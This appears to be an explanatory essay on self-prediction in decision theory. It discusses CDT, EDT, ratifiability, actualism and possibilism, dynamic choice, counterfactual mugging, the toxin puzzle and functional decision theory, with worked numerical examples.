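
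### Deliberating until the numbers settle

Many defenders of CDT think that Paul should keep revising his forecast and his values until the two agree. They build on Richard Jeffrey's idea of *ratifiability*. An option is ratifiable if someone who had decided on it would still prefer it to the alternatives. Skyrms (1990) explains in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that this idea brought the notion of equilibrium into the theory of individual choice. Under CDT, taking both boxes is ratifiable, but neither pressing the button nor leaving it alone is.

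In Skyrms's model of deliberation, a person becomes more confident that she will take an option as long as it looks better than the alternative, and the bigger the difference, the faster her confidence grows. Suppose Paul starts out 1% confident that he will press. Pressing is then worth +4.1, so his credence rises, perhaps to 4%, where pressing is still worth +1.4. If he overshoots to 10%, pressing is worth −4 and his credence falls. It settles at about 5.6%, where he has no reason to revise it. Schwarz puts this credence at 10% because he assumes that all pressers and no others are psychopaths. On either assumption, Paul's credence settles when he thinks there is a 10% chance that he is a psychopath.

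In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius wants a rational person to avoid decisions that she will regret as soon as she has made them. If Paul decided to press the button, he would regret the decision before he acted on it. Arntzenius shows that if a person revises her credences without sudden jumps, there is always at least one state in which she has no reason to revise them further, and he thinks that a rational person is always in such a state. In his theory, though, "rational" and "irrational" describe how confident one is that one will press the button, rather than the act of pressing it. He admits that this is "odd, to say the least".

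Joyce reaches much the same state in a different way. As Armendt describes his view, a person loses nothing by gathering evidence about what she will do while she deliberates, so she ought to use all of it before she acts. Her remaining options are then tied, and she may pick any of them.

So Paul ends up 5.6% confident of pressing. Both options are then worth 0 to him, which makes pressing permissible. Many people find that almost as hard to accept as being told to press. If he does choose to press, he will immediately have strong evidence that pressing will kill him. The man in Damascus is no better off, because when he is evenly divided he thinks each city gives him a 50% chance of survival, yet he is also 99% sure that he will die in whichever one he picks.

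It is also puzzling how Paul could be so confident of leaving the button alone. Ahmed objects that a person who is 90% sure of doing one thing while finding the alternative just as good seems to have given up his agency. Schwarz compares Paul to someone choosing between two equally appealing stacks of hay, who can settle on one and become confident of taking it while still finding them equally good. But Paul's decision, unlike that person's, would break the tie, because if he resolved not to press, pressing would be worth +5 again.

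Schwarz's second answer is that Paul can control how inclined he is to press but must leave the final choice to some process that doesn't involve reasons. This fits the numbers better, though accepting it means conceding much of Ahmed's point.

Armendt advises anyone who sees where this kind of deliberation is heading to "just pick". Working out the exact equilibrium is difficult in uneven cases, and thinking takes time. The advice suits the man in Damascus, who might as well toss a coin (unless, as in Weirich's version, Death punishes people who toss coins). It suits Paul less well. If he knows he settles ties with a fair coin, he should be 50% confident that he will press. Pressing is then worth −40, so the options are not tied. He could use the coin only if pressing because of a coin toss were no sign of psychopathy.

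### Judging each option on the supposition that one takes it

Marta, who accepts EDT, can easily decide whether to press the button. If she presses, she is 95% likely to be a psychopath, so pressing is worth 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 90, or −85. If she doesn't, she gets 0. She should not press, and she can work this out without estimating how likely she is to press. In Khan's version of Death in Damascus, she should stay where she is, since she is almost certain to die in either city and staying saves the cost of the journey. If the journey is free, the two cities are equally good.

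But the same method gives what many people consider bad advice in other cases. Egan describes Susan, who would enjoy smoking and knows that it doesn't cause cancer. In this example, smokers get cancer more often because a single condition tends to cause both smoking and cancer. According to EDT, Susan shouldn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the condition. Egan thinks it is plainly irrational to give up a harmless pleasure for this reason.

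Ellery Eells answered by appealing to self-knowledge, as some defenders of EDT do in Newcomb's problem. He argued that the condition can influence Susan's choice only through her beliefs and desires, so if she already knows that she wants to smoke, she learns nothing more about her health by smoking. Philosophers call this the *tickle defence*, after an imagined tickle that would reveal a person's condition before she chose.

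However, the defence would also take away Marta's easy answer about the button. If she had already learned from her desires all she could about whether she was a psychopath, pressing would give her no further evidence that she was one, and EDT would rank the options as CDT does. Khan examines a more detailed version by Simon Huttegger, in which a person gains this self-knowledge gradually as she deliberates. In Newcomb's problem, she ends up taking both boxes whatever the details. In Death in Damascus, the outcome can depend on exactly how her choice stops being evidence about where Death is, and under one plausible account she never reaches a firm answer.

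*Egan and Agents* proposes to keep EDT and add a test for cases, such as Newcomb's problem, where EDT would mislead the chooser. In those cases, she replaces her real conditional credences with fictional ones that are the same for every option. This would let Susan smoke. To also rule out Marta's pressing the button, the test has to treat the two cases differently, even though in both the act is a sign of a condition it does not cause.

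### Supposing something one would never do

*Confession of a causal decision theorist* defines a family that includes all of these theories. Each tells a person to choose the option with the best expected outcome on the supposition that she takes it, but they differ over how she should suppose this. On EDT, she supposes it as if she had just learned that she takes the option, while on CDT, she asks what would happen if she took it.

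Schwarz (2019) is otherwise content with causal decision theory (CDT), but *Why would you do that?* raises a problem about this. Suppose you have every reason to choose one option, and you will choose it. What would have been going on in your mind if you had chosen the other? You might have had different beliefs and desires that made it seem sensible. Or you might have had your actual beliefs and desires and acted against them, perhaps because of a glitch in your brain.

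Schwarz's example is a person who stays away from a cliff edge because she is afraid of heights. If supposing that she goes means supposing that she has a reason to, she will imagine herself unafraid and enjoying the view. That might well be better than staying behind afraid, which would imply that she should go. But she can't get rid of her fear by walking to the edge. And if her motives always changed to suit her choice, she could never choose badly by her own standards.

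If she keeps her fear and imagines a glitch, she gets a different wrong picture. She would find herself walking towards the edge for no reason, turn round in alarm and perhaps see a doctor. That outcome is irrelevant to deciding whether to visit a cliff. If she supposes there is some chance of each scenario, she combines the two mistakes.

Causal models do not settle the question. Sjölander treats a supposed act as an outside intervention that sets the act and leaves everything before it unchanged. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, similarly evaluates an option by what happens in possible situations that match the actual one in every fact the decision does not affect. The chooser was afraid before she decided, so on both approaches she should still be afraid. This rules out imagining her unafraid, but it does not explain why a frightened person is walking towards a cliff.

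The same difficulty affects ordinary choices. Suppose a friend asks Marta to give a speech at her wedding. Marta is terrified of speaking in public and is sure that she would say no. If she asks herself what it would be like to say yes, she could imagine three different things:

- She is the kind of person who says yes to speeches, and she enjoys it.
- She says yes in a moment of madness, panics and drops out the next day.
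- She says yes because she is fond of her friend, stays frightened and gives a shaky speech.

She would be happy to accept in the first case and appalled in the second, but she learns much about the choice she has only from the third.

Dmitri, a commenter on Schwarz's post, suggests a rule that picks out the shaky speech. When we suppose an act in order to decide about it, we should assume that our beliefs and desires don't suddenly change, and that we act for some reason that keeps motivating us until we finish, though it need not be our strongest. Similarly, *Decision and foreknowledge* argues that some apparent counterexamples to CDT are problems for our theories of supposition.

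Schwarz remains uneasy, because sometimes a person has no reason to do the thing she is supposing. Dmitri's rule doesn't explain what she would say if someone asked why she was walking to the cliff, or why the question wouldn't trouble her. The rule does work for most choices that people deliberate about, since they seldom deliberate for long about options with nothing in their favour.

The button case is harder because the motive for pressing is itself in doubt. A reader who is sure she would never press may imagine being someone who would, namely a psychopath, and so imagine that she dies. Or she may imagine that her hand presses the button through some glitch, and that she is an ordinary person who survives. Under CDT, supposing that she presses should not change how likely she thinks it is that she is a psychopath. If two readers disagree about whether to press, it is worth asking whom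 each imagined pressing before concluding that they hold different theories of choice.

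## Planning around one's own later choices

Many plans take more than one decision. A person decides now whether to begin, and she can later decide to stop. If she expects to stop halfway, beginning may be worse than doing nothing. Even Levi, who thinks a person can't predict a choice while she is still making it, would let her use this prediction, because it concerns a later choice. Philosophers disagree about what she should conclude from the prediction.

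### Professor Procrastinate

The standard case is Professor Procrastinate. Holly Smith (then Holly Goldman) published the first version in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave it its best-known form in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). Procrastinate gets an invitation to review a book. He is the best person to do it, and he has the time. It would be best if he said yes and then wrote the review. But if he said yes, he would keep putting the work off, even though nothing would stop him from doing it. The review would then come very late or not at all, which is the worst outcome. If he says no, the editor can ask somebody else.

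So he has to ask "What should I do?" about the invitation and "What would I do?" about the review. Suppose the possible outcomes have these values:

- Accept and write the review: 10
- Decline: 6
- Accept and don't write it: 0

If p is the chance that he would write the review after accepting, accepting is worth 10p and declining is worth 6, so he should accept only if p is above 60%. The threshold is higher if failing to write it would do more harm. If an unwritten review would make the book's author lose her job, and that outcome is worth −90 instead of 0, accepting is worth 100p − 90, and he should accept only if p is above 96%.

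In these sums, his later choice is something to estimate and allow for, like the weather. Some philosophers doubt that he is entitled to treat his own free choices this way. To isolate the issue, they usually suppose that he certainly wouldn't write the review.

### What he could do and what he would do

*Actualists* think Procrastinate ought to decline, because what he ought to do now depends on what he would freely do later, and he would not write the review. *Possibilists* think he ought to accept, because what he ought to do now depends only on what he could do later, and he could write the review, which makes accepting part of the best course open to him. Both sides agree that he is able to write it and that he won't.

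The main complaint against actualism is that it excuses people because of their own vices. A conscientious colleague with the same invitation would be obliged to accept it, but Procrastinate would not, because he is lazy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives a much more extreme example, in which a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could easily kill nobody, but on a simple actualist view he ought to kill the one, since that is better than what he would otherwise do.

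Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, have a partial answer. In a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, they accept that Procrastinate ought to say no and also that he ought to say yes and then write. He can't do both, but he can still do everything he ought to do. He ought to say no only because he wouldn't write the review, so if he said yes and wrote it, he would have had no obligation to say no. In a passage from *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they say that which options to compare depends on "exactly which question you want the answer to". He should say no if we compare saying yes with saying no, but he should say yes and write if we compare whole courses of action.

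Jackson and Pargetter have to give up the principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. They also do not tell Procrastinate which of his two obligations to act on, though he has to reply to the editor.

Possibilists face the opposite complaint, that they recommend foreseeable disasters. In *What's wrong with possibilism*, Woodard imagines a man who must say now whether he will help at a charity event. He could help but wouldn't, and if he says yes and doesn't turn up, the charity will collapse and many people will suffer. Possibilists must still say that he ought to accept, however great the harm. Their view looks just as odd when only the person's own interests are at stake. It can imply that someone should buy a plane ticket she could use but knows she won't, which would waste her money.

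Possibilists usually reply that Procrastinate has an unconditional obligation to accept the review and write it, but a conditional obligation to decline, given that he won't write it. A friend who knows him well should also advise him to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, admits this but thinks the advice would be useful but false, like that of a parent who tells a contrary child to turn left when the child needs to turn right. This may be a fair account of what a friend should say, but Procrastinate knows everything about himself that the friend knows, and he can't trick himself into writing the review by telling himself something false.

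Possibilists can also excuse people too easily. In another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andy will give his spare money to charity tomorrow only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer, which bores him. If he plays video games tonight, he will spend the money on more games. Because he *could* play games tonight and still give the money away, possibilists have to say that he may play, while actualists can say that he should read.

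Woodard suggests that the two sides have noticed different kinds of reason. Actualists see accepting an invitation as a cause of what follows, whereas possibilists see it as part of a pattern of action that the person could complete. Both kinds of reason might matter in the same case. This view is more believable than one that ignores all facts about what a person would do, though Woodard leaves open when an action's place in a good pattern gives someone a reason to do it.

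### What a decision today can secure

It matters why Procrastinate wouldn't write the review. Perhaps he wouldn't stick to any decision he made today until the deadline. Or perhaps he would write the review if he firmly decided to today, but if he accepted, he would do it just to please the editor, without intending to write anything. In the second case, it is odd for him to say, "I'd better decline, because I wouldn't write it," when he could decide now to write it and would then do so.

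*Securitists* hold that a person's later free choices can affect what she ought to do now only if she can't yet control them. Cohen and Timmerman (2016), in *Actualism Has Control Issues*, support a similar view with a case about a sadistic doctor. She can cure her patient completely with two shots of one drug, or partly, giving him half as many years, with two shots of another. If she gives any other combination, or nothing, he will die. If she began the complete cure, she would withhold the second shot. Actualists conclude that she ought to give the partial cure.

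In fact she is about to give him no shots. Actualists do not accept this as an excuse for withholding the first shot, but they do count her later refusal as a reason against starting the complete cure. Cohen and Timmerman find this difference arbitrary if she has the same control over both shots. They propose that she must cure him completely if she could form an intention now that would carry her through the whole treatment, and that otherwise she should give the partial cure.

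Securitism still excuses some people because of their faults. If no decision today would get the review written, Procrastinate has no obligation to accept, so a hopeless procrastinator has fewer duties than a slightly lazy one. To avoid this, *hybridists* use two senses of "ought". Timmerman and Cohen, in *Actualism and possibilism*, describe a woman who can't stand her friend's music and would be cruel to her if she went to the friend's gig. Morally she ought to go and be supportive, so she does something wrong by staying away. But practically she ought to stay away, because she would do something worse if she went.

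The table applies the four views to the two versions of Procrastinate's case, using the simple form of actualism.

| View | No decision today would get the review written | A firm decision today would, but he would accept without making one |
|---|---|---|
| Actualism | Decline | Decline |
| Possibilism | Accept | Accept |
| Securitism | Decline | Accept and decide to write |
| Hybridism | Morally accept, practically decline | Accept and decide to write |

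Securitists and hybridists agree about how he should answer the editor, but they disagree about whether he has done anything wrong if he declines because he knows he is hopeless. The disagreement matters for whether to blame him.

Another objection to securitism is that what it says a person ought to do later can change by the time she has to act. Cohen and Timmerman regard this objection as serious in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*. Suppose Alice should turn down a wedding invitation because she would get drunk and ruin the party. She could spend the evening working on a paper, but no decision she makes this morning would stop her from playing video games instead. Under securitism, as of this morning, playing games is part of what she ought to do tonight. But by the evening she will be able to make herself work, and then she ought to work.

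The change is harmless as planning advice, even though saying that Alice is obliged to play games sounds wrong. She should not promise anyone this morning that the paper will be done by midnight, and she should try to write it this evening.

### Ignoring, planning around or sticking to a plan

Decision theorists study the same difficulty under the name *dynamic choice*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains that a series of choices can serve a person badly even though each one seems to suit her concerns perfectly well. In a simple economic model, this happens to procrastinators because they give extra weight to whatever is immediate.

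Suppose writing the review takes Procrastinate 8 units of effort on the day he does it and brings him 12 units of benefit later, and he counts everything that isn't immediate at half its value. When he thinks about writing it tomorrow, he halves both figures, so the review is worth 6 − 4, or +2. When tomorrow comes, he counts the effort in full and the review is worth 6 − 8, or −2, so every day he would rather write it the next day.

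He can respond to this in three ways. If he chooses *naively*, he accepts the invitation because writing the review tomorrow is a good plan and he assumes he will carry it out. *Sophisticated present bias* explains that a naive person reasons forward from today, while a *sophisticated* one foresees that she will give in to temptation. A sophisticated Procrastinate starts from the last day, sees that he won't write the review, and works back to whether to accept the invitation.

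He could still accept and promise a colleague a forfeit worth 5 units, payable on the last day if the review isn't finished. The forfeit would make not writing (−5) worse than writing (−2) on that day, so he would write.

The third way is *resolute* choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended. A resolute person makes a plan and carries it out because it was her plan, even if she would choose differently if she considered only what lies ahead. A resolute Procrastinate accepts the invitation, writes the review and gets the outcome worth 10 without a forfeit. A sophisticated one who declines gets 6, and a naive one gets 0.

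When the day comes, Procrastinate may wonder why he should care about last month's plan if he would now rather do something else. A defender of resolute choice can answer that people who reopen every plan this way do worse by their own standards, and that Procrastinate knew this when he made the plan. This is a good reason to become resolute, but it doesn't show that he already is. If he accepts because he has made a resolution that he has only a 20% chance of keeping, he is choosing naively.

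McClennen's aim was also narrower than curing procrastination. His chapter *Connections* (1990) presents resolute choice as a solution for people who evaluate options in ways that conflict with standard expected utility theory and who therefore have trouble keeping their choices consistent over time.

Possibilists need not be mistaken about what they will do, as naive choosers are, even though they can seem to recommend naive choice. A possibilist Procrastinate might be sure that he will never write the review and still think that he ought to accept. He also differs from a resolute chooser, who actually writes the review.

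### Managing one's faults without profiting from them

White, who described the man predicting that he would gamble away his money, thinks people may sometimes plan around their own failings. In *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, he imagines someone wondering whether to phone her mother on Mother's Day. A kind phone call would be best, but their calls usually go badly, and she expects to say something cruel. An email would be disappointing but much better than a cruel call. White thinks she should probably send the email. She can admit that she would be responsible for anything she said on the phone and still doubt that she would keep to a decision to be kind.

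White does not think this kind of reasoning is always acceptable. In White's example, a friend has just told Pierre an embarrassing secret, expecting him to keep it, but Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly let it out one day. If he tells it tonight, he can at least impress some popular people. Since he expects to betray his friend anyway, a simple comparison of outcomes may favour doing it when he can gain. White thinks Pierre is just giving in to his fault.

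The difference lies in their reasons. The daughter sends an email to spare her mother's feelings, which is also a reason to phone and be kind. Pierre wants to be popular, but his duty to his friend already outweighed that. White therefore proposes a limit on *opportunism*. People may choose a second-best course because they expect to fail at the best one, but only for reasons that don't conflict with it. Pierre could tell the secret now if he would otherwise blurt it out later and do his friend more harm, because he would be telling it to protect his friend, which is also a reason to keep quiet.

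White's limit can change whether Procrastinate should accept the invitation. Suppose that 4 of the 6 units for declining come from the competent review that somebody else would write, and the other 2 from pleasing a colleague who has a grudge against the book's author. Pleasing the colleague is a reason against writing the review, but the reasons for writing it outweigh that one, so it can't help justify declining. Only the other 4 units count, which lowers the chance of writing above which he should accept from 60% to 40%. If he is 50% likely to write the review, he should decline on the ordinary calculation but accept on White's.

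White applies the limit to prudence as well. A man who doubts that he will stick to his diet shouldn't use that doubt as an excuse to eat pizza today. The rule is harder to accept here than in Pierre's case, where each betrayal wrongs a friend. A single salad may do the man no good if he is certain to abandon the diet tomorrow. But he would need to be very sure that he will abandon it, and eating the pizza makes that more likely.

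White is less certain about Patty, who is giving up smoking but keeps a nearly full packet of cigarettes. She reasons that she will probably start again, and that keeping the packet will then save her $10. Her thrift doesn't conflict with quitting, so the limit on opportunism doesn't rule it out. But throwing the packet away would help her quit. White suspects that people should give less weight to what such steps would cost them if they failed, though he allows that throwing the packet away might be worthwhile even without this adjustment. If it raised her chance of quitting by only one percentage point, it would be worth the $10 if she valued quitting at more than $1,000.

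### Promising and resolving against the evidence

Berislav Marušić is more suspicious of forecasts like these. In *Promising against the Evidence* (2013) and a later book, he argues that people may sincerely promise or resolve to do something important even when their evidence shows a significant chance that they won't. If doing it is up to them, he thinks they should settle whether they will by looking at the reasons for doing it, and that they evade the decision if they instead ask how they usually behave.

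In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler use the marathon case that Vavova borrowed, but give one runner both kinds of uncertainty. She has an 80% chance of getting a place through the lottery and, if she gets one, an 80% chance of actually running. Her decision can depend only on the lottery. She can sensibly decide to run if she gets a place, but she can't decide to run "unless I don't".

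Marušić and Schwenkler say she can also make an exception for an injured ankle, but not for waking up on the day and wanting to stay in bed, because only the injury would give her a reason not to run. They think she should still take the difficulty of the race seriously, by joining a training group or watching films about runners in the week before, but shouldn't turn that difficulty into a forecast. If she did, she would have to think, "I will run, though there is a 20% chance that I won't," which they consider incoherent.

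They do not say that she *knows* she will run. They compare her to someone who has done a long calculation correctly but doesn't know the answer, because she has evidence that she often makes mistakes.

White replies that people can forecast a later act without treating it as beyond their control. The daughter who expects to be cruel on the phone thinks only that she can't settle *now* how she will act. Marušić also worries that people who rely on forecasts will give too little weight to important reasons. White answers with the example of a criminal outside a police station who will probably lose his nerve if he goes in to confess. Confessing may matter so much that he should go in anyway. An important aim can therefore justify an attempt even when the forecast is that it will probably fail.

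White has the stronger argument here, because the runner seems to need forecasts even to follow Marušić and Schwenkler's advice. She can hardly choose between training alone, joining a group and paying for a personal trainer without some idea of how much each would improve her chances. Marušić is more convincing about what she should do once she has chosen. If she keeps treating her 80% as a fact about herself, like her height, she may not try as hard when the training gets difficult.

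Promises raise a further problem because other people rely on them. If Procrastinate resolves to write a novel and fails, the loss is mostly his own, but if he promises the editor a review, she stops looking for another reviewer. Perhaps he can make that promise sincerely even if he has only a 20% chance of keeping it, but he should tell her about his record before she relies on it.

### Which act, and can a decision now secure it?

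Someone who has a forecast of her own conduct and wonders what to do with it can ask two questions.

1. *Is the predicted act the one I am deciding on now, or a later one?* If it is the one she is deciding on now, its being likely is no reason to do it. It matters only if it is evidence about what her options would cause, as with the psychopath button.
2. *If it is a later act, can I secure it by a decision now?* If she can, she should make that decision and rely on it. If she can't, she should plan around the chance that she won't do it.

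A decision rarely guarantees a later act, so a planner should use the chance that she would follow through after taking reasonable steps to improve it. If Procrastinate just says yes, he may have a 20% chance of writing the review. Suppose he would have a 70% chance if he cleared two weekends and promised a colleague a draft. Accepting would then be worth 7, and he should accept as long as the burden of these arrangements is less than 1. If he declined because of the 20% figure, he would be relying on a chance he could have raised.

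The same forecast can be useful at one time and irrelevant a few hours later. On Friday night, Marta has a 70% chance of staying in bed the next morning, which is a good reason to ask her neighbour to knock on her door at seven. But that forecast gives her no reason to stay in bed once the neighbour knocks.

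## Choosing when someone else has predicted the choice

Because the forecast was that she would stay in bed, Marta arranged for a knock on her door. Other people can also act on forecasts of what she will do. A bank lends to customers it expects to repay, and an editor sends books to reviewers she expects to finish. What they offer Marta depends on what she would do later, whatever she thinks she ought to do. When the time comes, she usually still has a reason to do it, such as a contract or her reputation, but in several well-known thought experiments the act that earns the reward does her no good by the time she has to do it.

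### Paying after the coin has landed

Vladimir Nesov describes one of these cases in *Counterfactual Mugging*. A stranger who never lies and can predict what anyone would do tells Paul that he has tossed a fair coin. It landed tails, so he is asking Paul for $100. If it had landed heads, he would have given Paul $10,000, but only if he had predicted that Paul would pay on tails. Paul hadn't heard of the game before the toss, and he will never meet the stranger again.

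Before the toss, being someone who would pay is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, while being someone who would refuse is worth nothing. But once Paul knows that the coin landed tails, he can no longer get the $10,000, and he will be $100 better off if he refuses.

The stranger predicts what people would do, and their opinions about what they should do make no difference to him.

| Opinion about paying | What the person would do | Result on heads | Result on tails | Average |
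|---|---|---|---|---|
| One should pay | Pay | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| One should pay | Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| One should refuse | Pay | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| One should refuse | Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Someone in the second row accepts the arithmetic and tells her friends that one ought to pay, but she can't bring herself to hand over money for nothing, so she earns no more than a person who thinks the whole idea is silly. Someone in the third row also thinks it is silly, but he gives in to anyone who asks firmly, so on average he does as well as a convinced payer. So if a reader answers "I should pay", we still don't know what the stranger would have given her.

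Payers do better on average even if the stranger is sometimes wrong. If he predicts payers and refusers correctly with the same probability r, a payer can expect $5,000r − $50 and a refuser $5,000(1 − r), so the payer's expected amount is higher whenever r is above 0.505.

A commenter on Nesov's post offers a more ordinary version. A lottery has two tickets left at $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Most people who replied thought you should pay him. But others pointed out that you have a friendship to look after, and that Bob might have given you the winnings whether or not you were the sort of person who pays people back. Without those two features, it is much less obvious that you should pay.

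### The driver and the transparent boxes

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) takes a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a hitchhiker will die in the desert unless a passing driver takes her to town. She has no cash, but she could withdraw $1,000 when they arrive. The driver cares only about money and is very good at reading people, so he will take her only if he expects her to pay. If she would pay, she lives and is $1,000 poorer, and if she wouldn't, he drives on. But once she is in town, he can't make her pay, and she is safe whether or not she does.

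Marta, like Paul, would keep the $1,000. At the cash machine, she would already know she had survived, so paying would bring her no further good news. But the driver can foresee that neither of them would pay, so neither would get a lift.

Being a person who pays saved the hitchhiker's life. Paul would gain nothing from paying the stranger, because he would have benefited only if the coin had landed the other way. This difference makes paying the driver easier to accept, as do gratitude and honesty. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that these moral overtones affect people's intuitions about the case.

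Yudkowsky and Soares therefore compare the hitchhiker's choice with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor has filled the second box or left it empty as usual, but the player can see which before she chooses. If she sees the million and leaves the $1,000 behind, she gives up $1,000 she could safely keep, as the hitchhiker does when she pays. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the two choices as equivalent.

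The question "What would you do?" is incomplete for the transparent boxes, because a player might do one thing on seeing the million and another on seeing an empty box. A full answer is a *policy*, a rule stating what the player does in each situation they might face. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) distinguish four policies in *The philosopher's paradox*. The averages below assume that the predictor is right 99% of the time about people who always do the same thing, and that she fills the box half the time for everyone else.

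| Policy | If the million is there | If it is missing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Always take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Take one box only if the million is there | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $500,500 |
| Take one box only if the million is missing | $1,001,000 | $0 | $500,500 |

The predictor can't be wrong about people with the third policy, who do whatever she predicted, or right about people with the fourth, who do the opposite. Viger and colleagues conclude that the case makes sense only if few people have the fourth policy. Even then, always taking one box is the best policy, although it means leaving money behind no matter what one sees.

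Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from the value of information. Economists commonly assume that a fully rational person never expects to be worse off for learning something, but Marta does. With an opaque box and a predictor who is right 90% of the time, she takes one box and expects $900,000. If she could see inside, she would take both, so she expects only $101,000. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $799,000 not to see inside.

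Buying the blindfold may be less odd than it sounds, because people are often safer when others know that they are ignorant. Robbers have little reason to threaten a shop assistant who doesn't know the combination of the safe. But the assistant's ignorance keeps robbers away, whereas Marta would buy the blindfold even after the predictor had filled the boxes, when it could no longer affect their contents. So the argument against EDT is fair. It has less force against CDT, because Paul takes both boxes whether or not he can see inside, and he would pay nothing for a blindfold.

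### Intending to drink the toxin

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) makes the reward depend on an intention. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you have it, the money will be in your account by ten tomorrow morning. Once you have been paid, you are free to change your mind and not drink the toxin.

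You would gladly drink the toxin if you had to, since a million dollars is worth a day of illness. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You know this in advance, and if you plan to intend tonight and change your mind tomorrow, you don't intend to drink. The contract also rules out the obvious remedies, such as hiring a hypnotist or promising that, if you don't drink, you will give your savings to a political party you detest.

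Kavka argues that an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting. The million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to drink it. People can't form an intention just because they would be rewarded for having it, and the same is true of beliefs.

Unlike the marathon runner, who has good reasons to set against her poor record, you have nothing to set against the forecast that you won't drink, because it is based on the fact that you will have no reason to. The scanner detects only your intention, whereas Newcomb's predictor would also consider whether you were going to change your mind. Someone who sincerely intended to drink, and then surprised herself by pouring the toxin away, would therefore keep the million.

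### Choosing a policy

In all four cases, CDT recommends the act that does best from the moment of choice onwards, and people who predictably choose that way are offered less. Some writers conclude that a person should choose the best policy and then do whatever it requires.

*Updateless decision theory* applies this directly to the coin. When Paul learns that it landed tails, he should still pay, because before he knew the result he would have wanted to commit himself to paying. He should not re-evaluate his options using only the outcomes that are still possible.

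*Functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, starts from how the prediction is made. If two pocket calculators work out the same sum, they show the same result, though neither affects the other. Similarly, a good predictor of the hitchhiker's choice has in effect already worked through the reasoning she will use in town. So at the cash machine she should ask what would have happened if that reasoning led to "pay" and if it led to "don't pay". The driver would have picked her up in the first case and left her in the desert in the second, so she should pay.

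One of Nesov's commenters argues that you should pay the stranger because, if you want to be the sort of person who does X in situation Y, "you'd better bloody well do X" when Y happens.

The argument is weakest at this step. Nearly everyone accepts that Paul should have committed himself to paying if he had heard about the coin in advance. But he didn't hear about it and made no commitment. He can grant that refusing would have cost him $10,000 on heads, and still ask why that should matter now that the coin has landed tails. Repeating that the deal was good doesn't help, because he already agrees. In Newcomb's problem, a person who acts as if she had committed herself to one box usually finds the million there, whereas Paul just loses $100 if he acts after tails as if he had committed himself to paying. If the stranger had asked for Paul's right hand, in return for having been ready to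 save his life on heads, few people would think that a commitment he never made settled the matter.

Defenders of paying can answer that Paul is choosing how to reason, and that reasoning in a way that predictably loses money is bad by his own standards. This gives him a good reason to change how he reasons before he meets anyone like the stranger, but it is not obviously a reason to have changed already.

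Defenders of the policy view also have to specify how much Paul should pretend not to know. Setting aside the result of the toss seems natural. But if the stranger had instead used the ten-thousandth digit of pi, paying out if it was even and asking for money if it was odd, Paul would have to evaluate a policy partly by what it would earn him if arithmetic were different. He could also evaluate policies as if he had no evidence that the stranger existed. In that case he would have to consider a rival, imagined by another of Nesov's commenters, who gives $10,000 to people who *wouldn't* pay the stranger. If p is the chance of meeting the rival instead, payers can expect $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusers $10,000 × p, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about 33%. Paul can ignore the rival once the stranger arrives, but if he may take that arrival into account, he needs a reason why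 he may not also take the result of the toss into account.

### Schwarz's objections to FDT

Schwarz refereed a version of the paper on FDT for a philosophy journal and published his criticisms as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He defends the view, which he calls the standard lore, that it can be better to be someone who acts irrationally.

Schwarz's main example is blackmail. You can escape ruin by paying $1, once, to a blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting who will pay. Under functional decision theory (FDT), you should refuse, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is insane, because you are already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

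Refusing to pay the blackmailer is the better policy only if he predicts very accurately. Suppose that exposure would cost you $100,000 and that he approaches only people he expects to pay. Someone who would pay loses about $1. Someone who would refuse loses nothing if he predicts this correctly and $100,000 if he doesn't. Refusing is therefore better only if he misjudges such people less than about once in 100,000 times. An ordinary blackmailer makes mistakes far more often than that, so one should pay him the $1 even if one chooses by policy. If the blackmailer is nearly perfect, a follower of FDT has to refuse even in the rare case where he has misjudged her, and so lose $100,000 to save $1.

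Schwarz admits that this is not much of an objection by itself, since neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts. He also disputes the claim that followers of FDT do better. Among people who have received the blackmailer's demand, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. Refusers do better only if we also count the demands they never receive. Schwarz thinks it makes sense to count these if we are asking what decision rule an engineer should build into an agent. But the best rule then depends on the agent's surroundings, and if somebody set out to punish followers of FDT, the engineer would be wise to use a different one.

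In another of his examples, a man is sure that having children would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the son would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under FDT he should have children. A follower of CDT with the same father would remain childless and have a much better life. Choosing by FDT therefore differs from choosing the best disposition for oneself, because the son's own disposition had no effect on his father.

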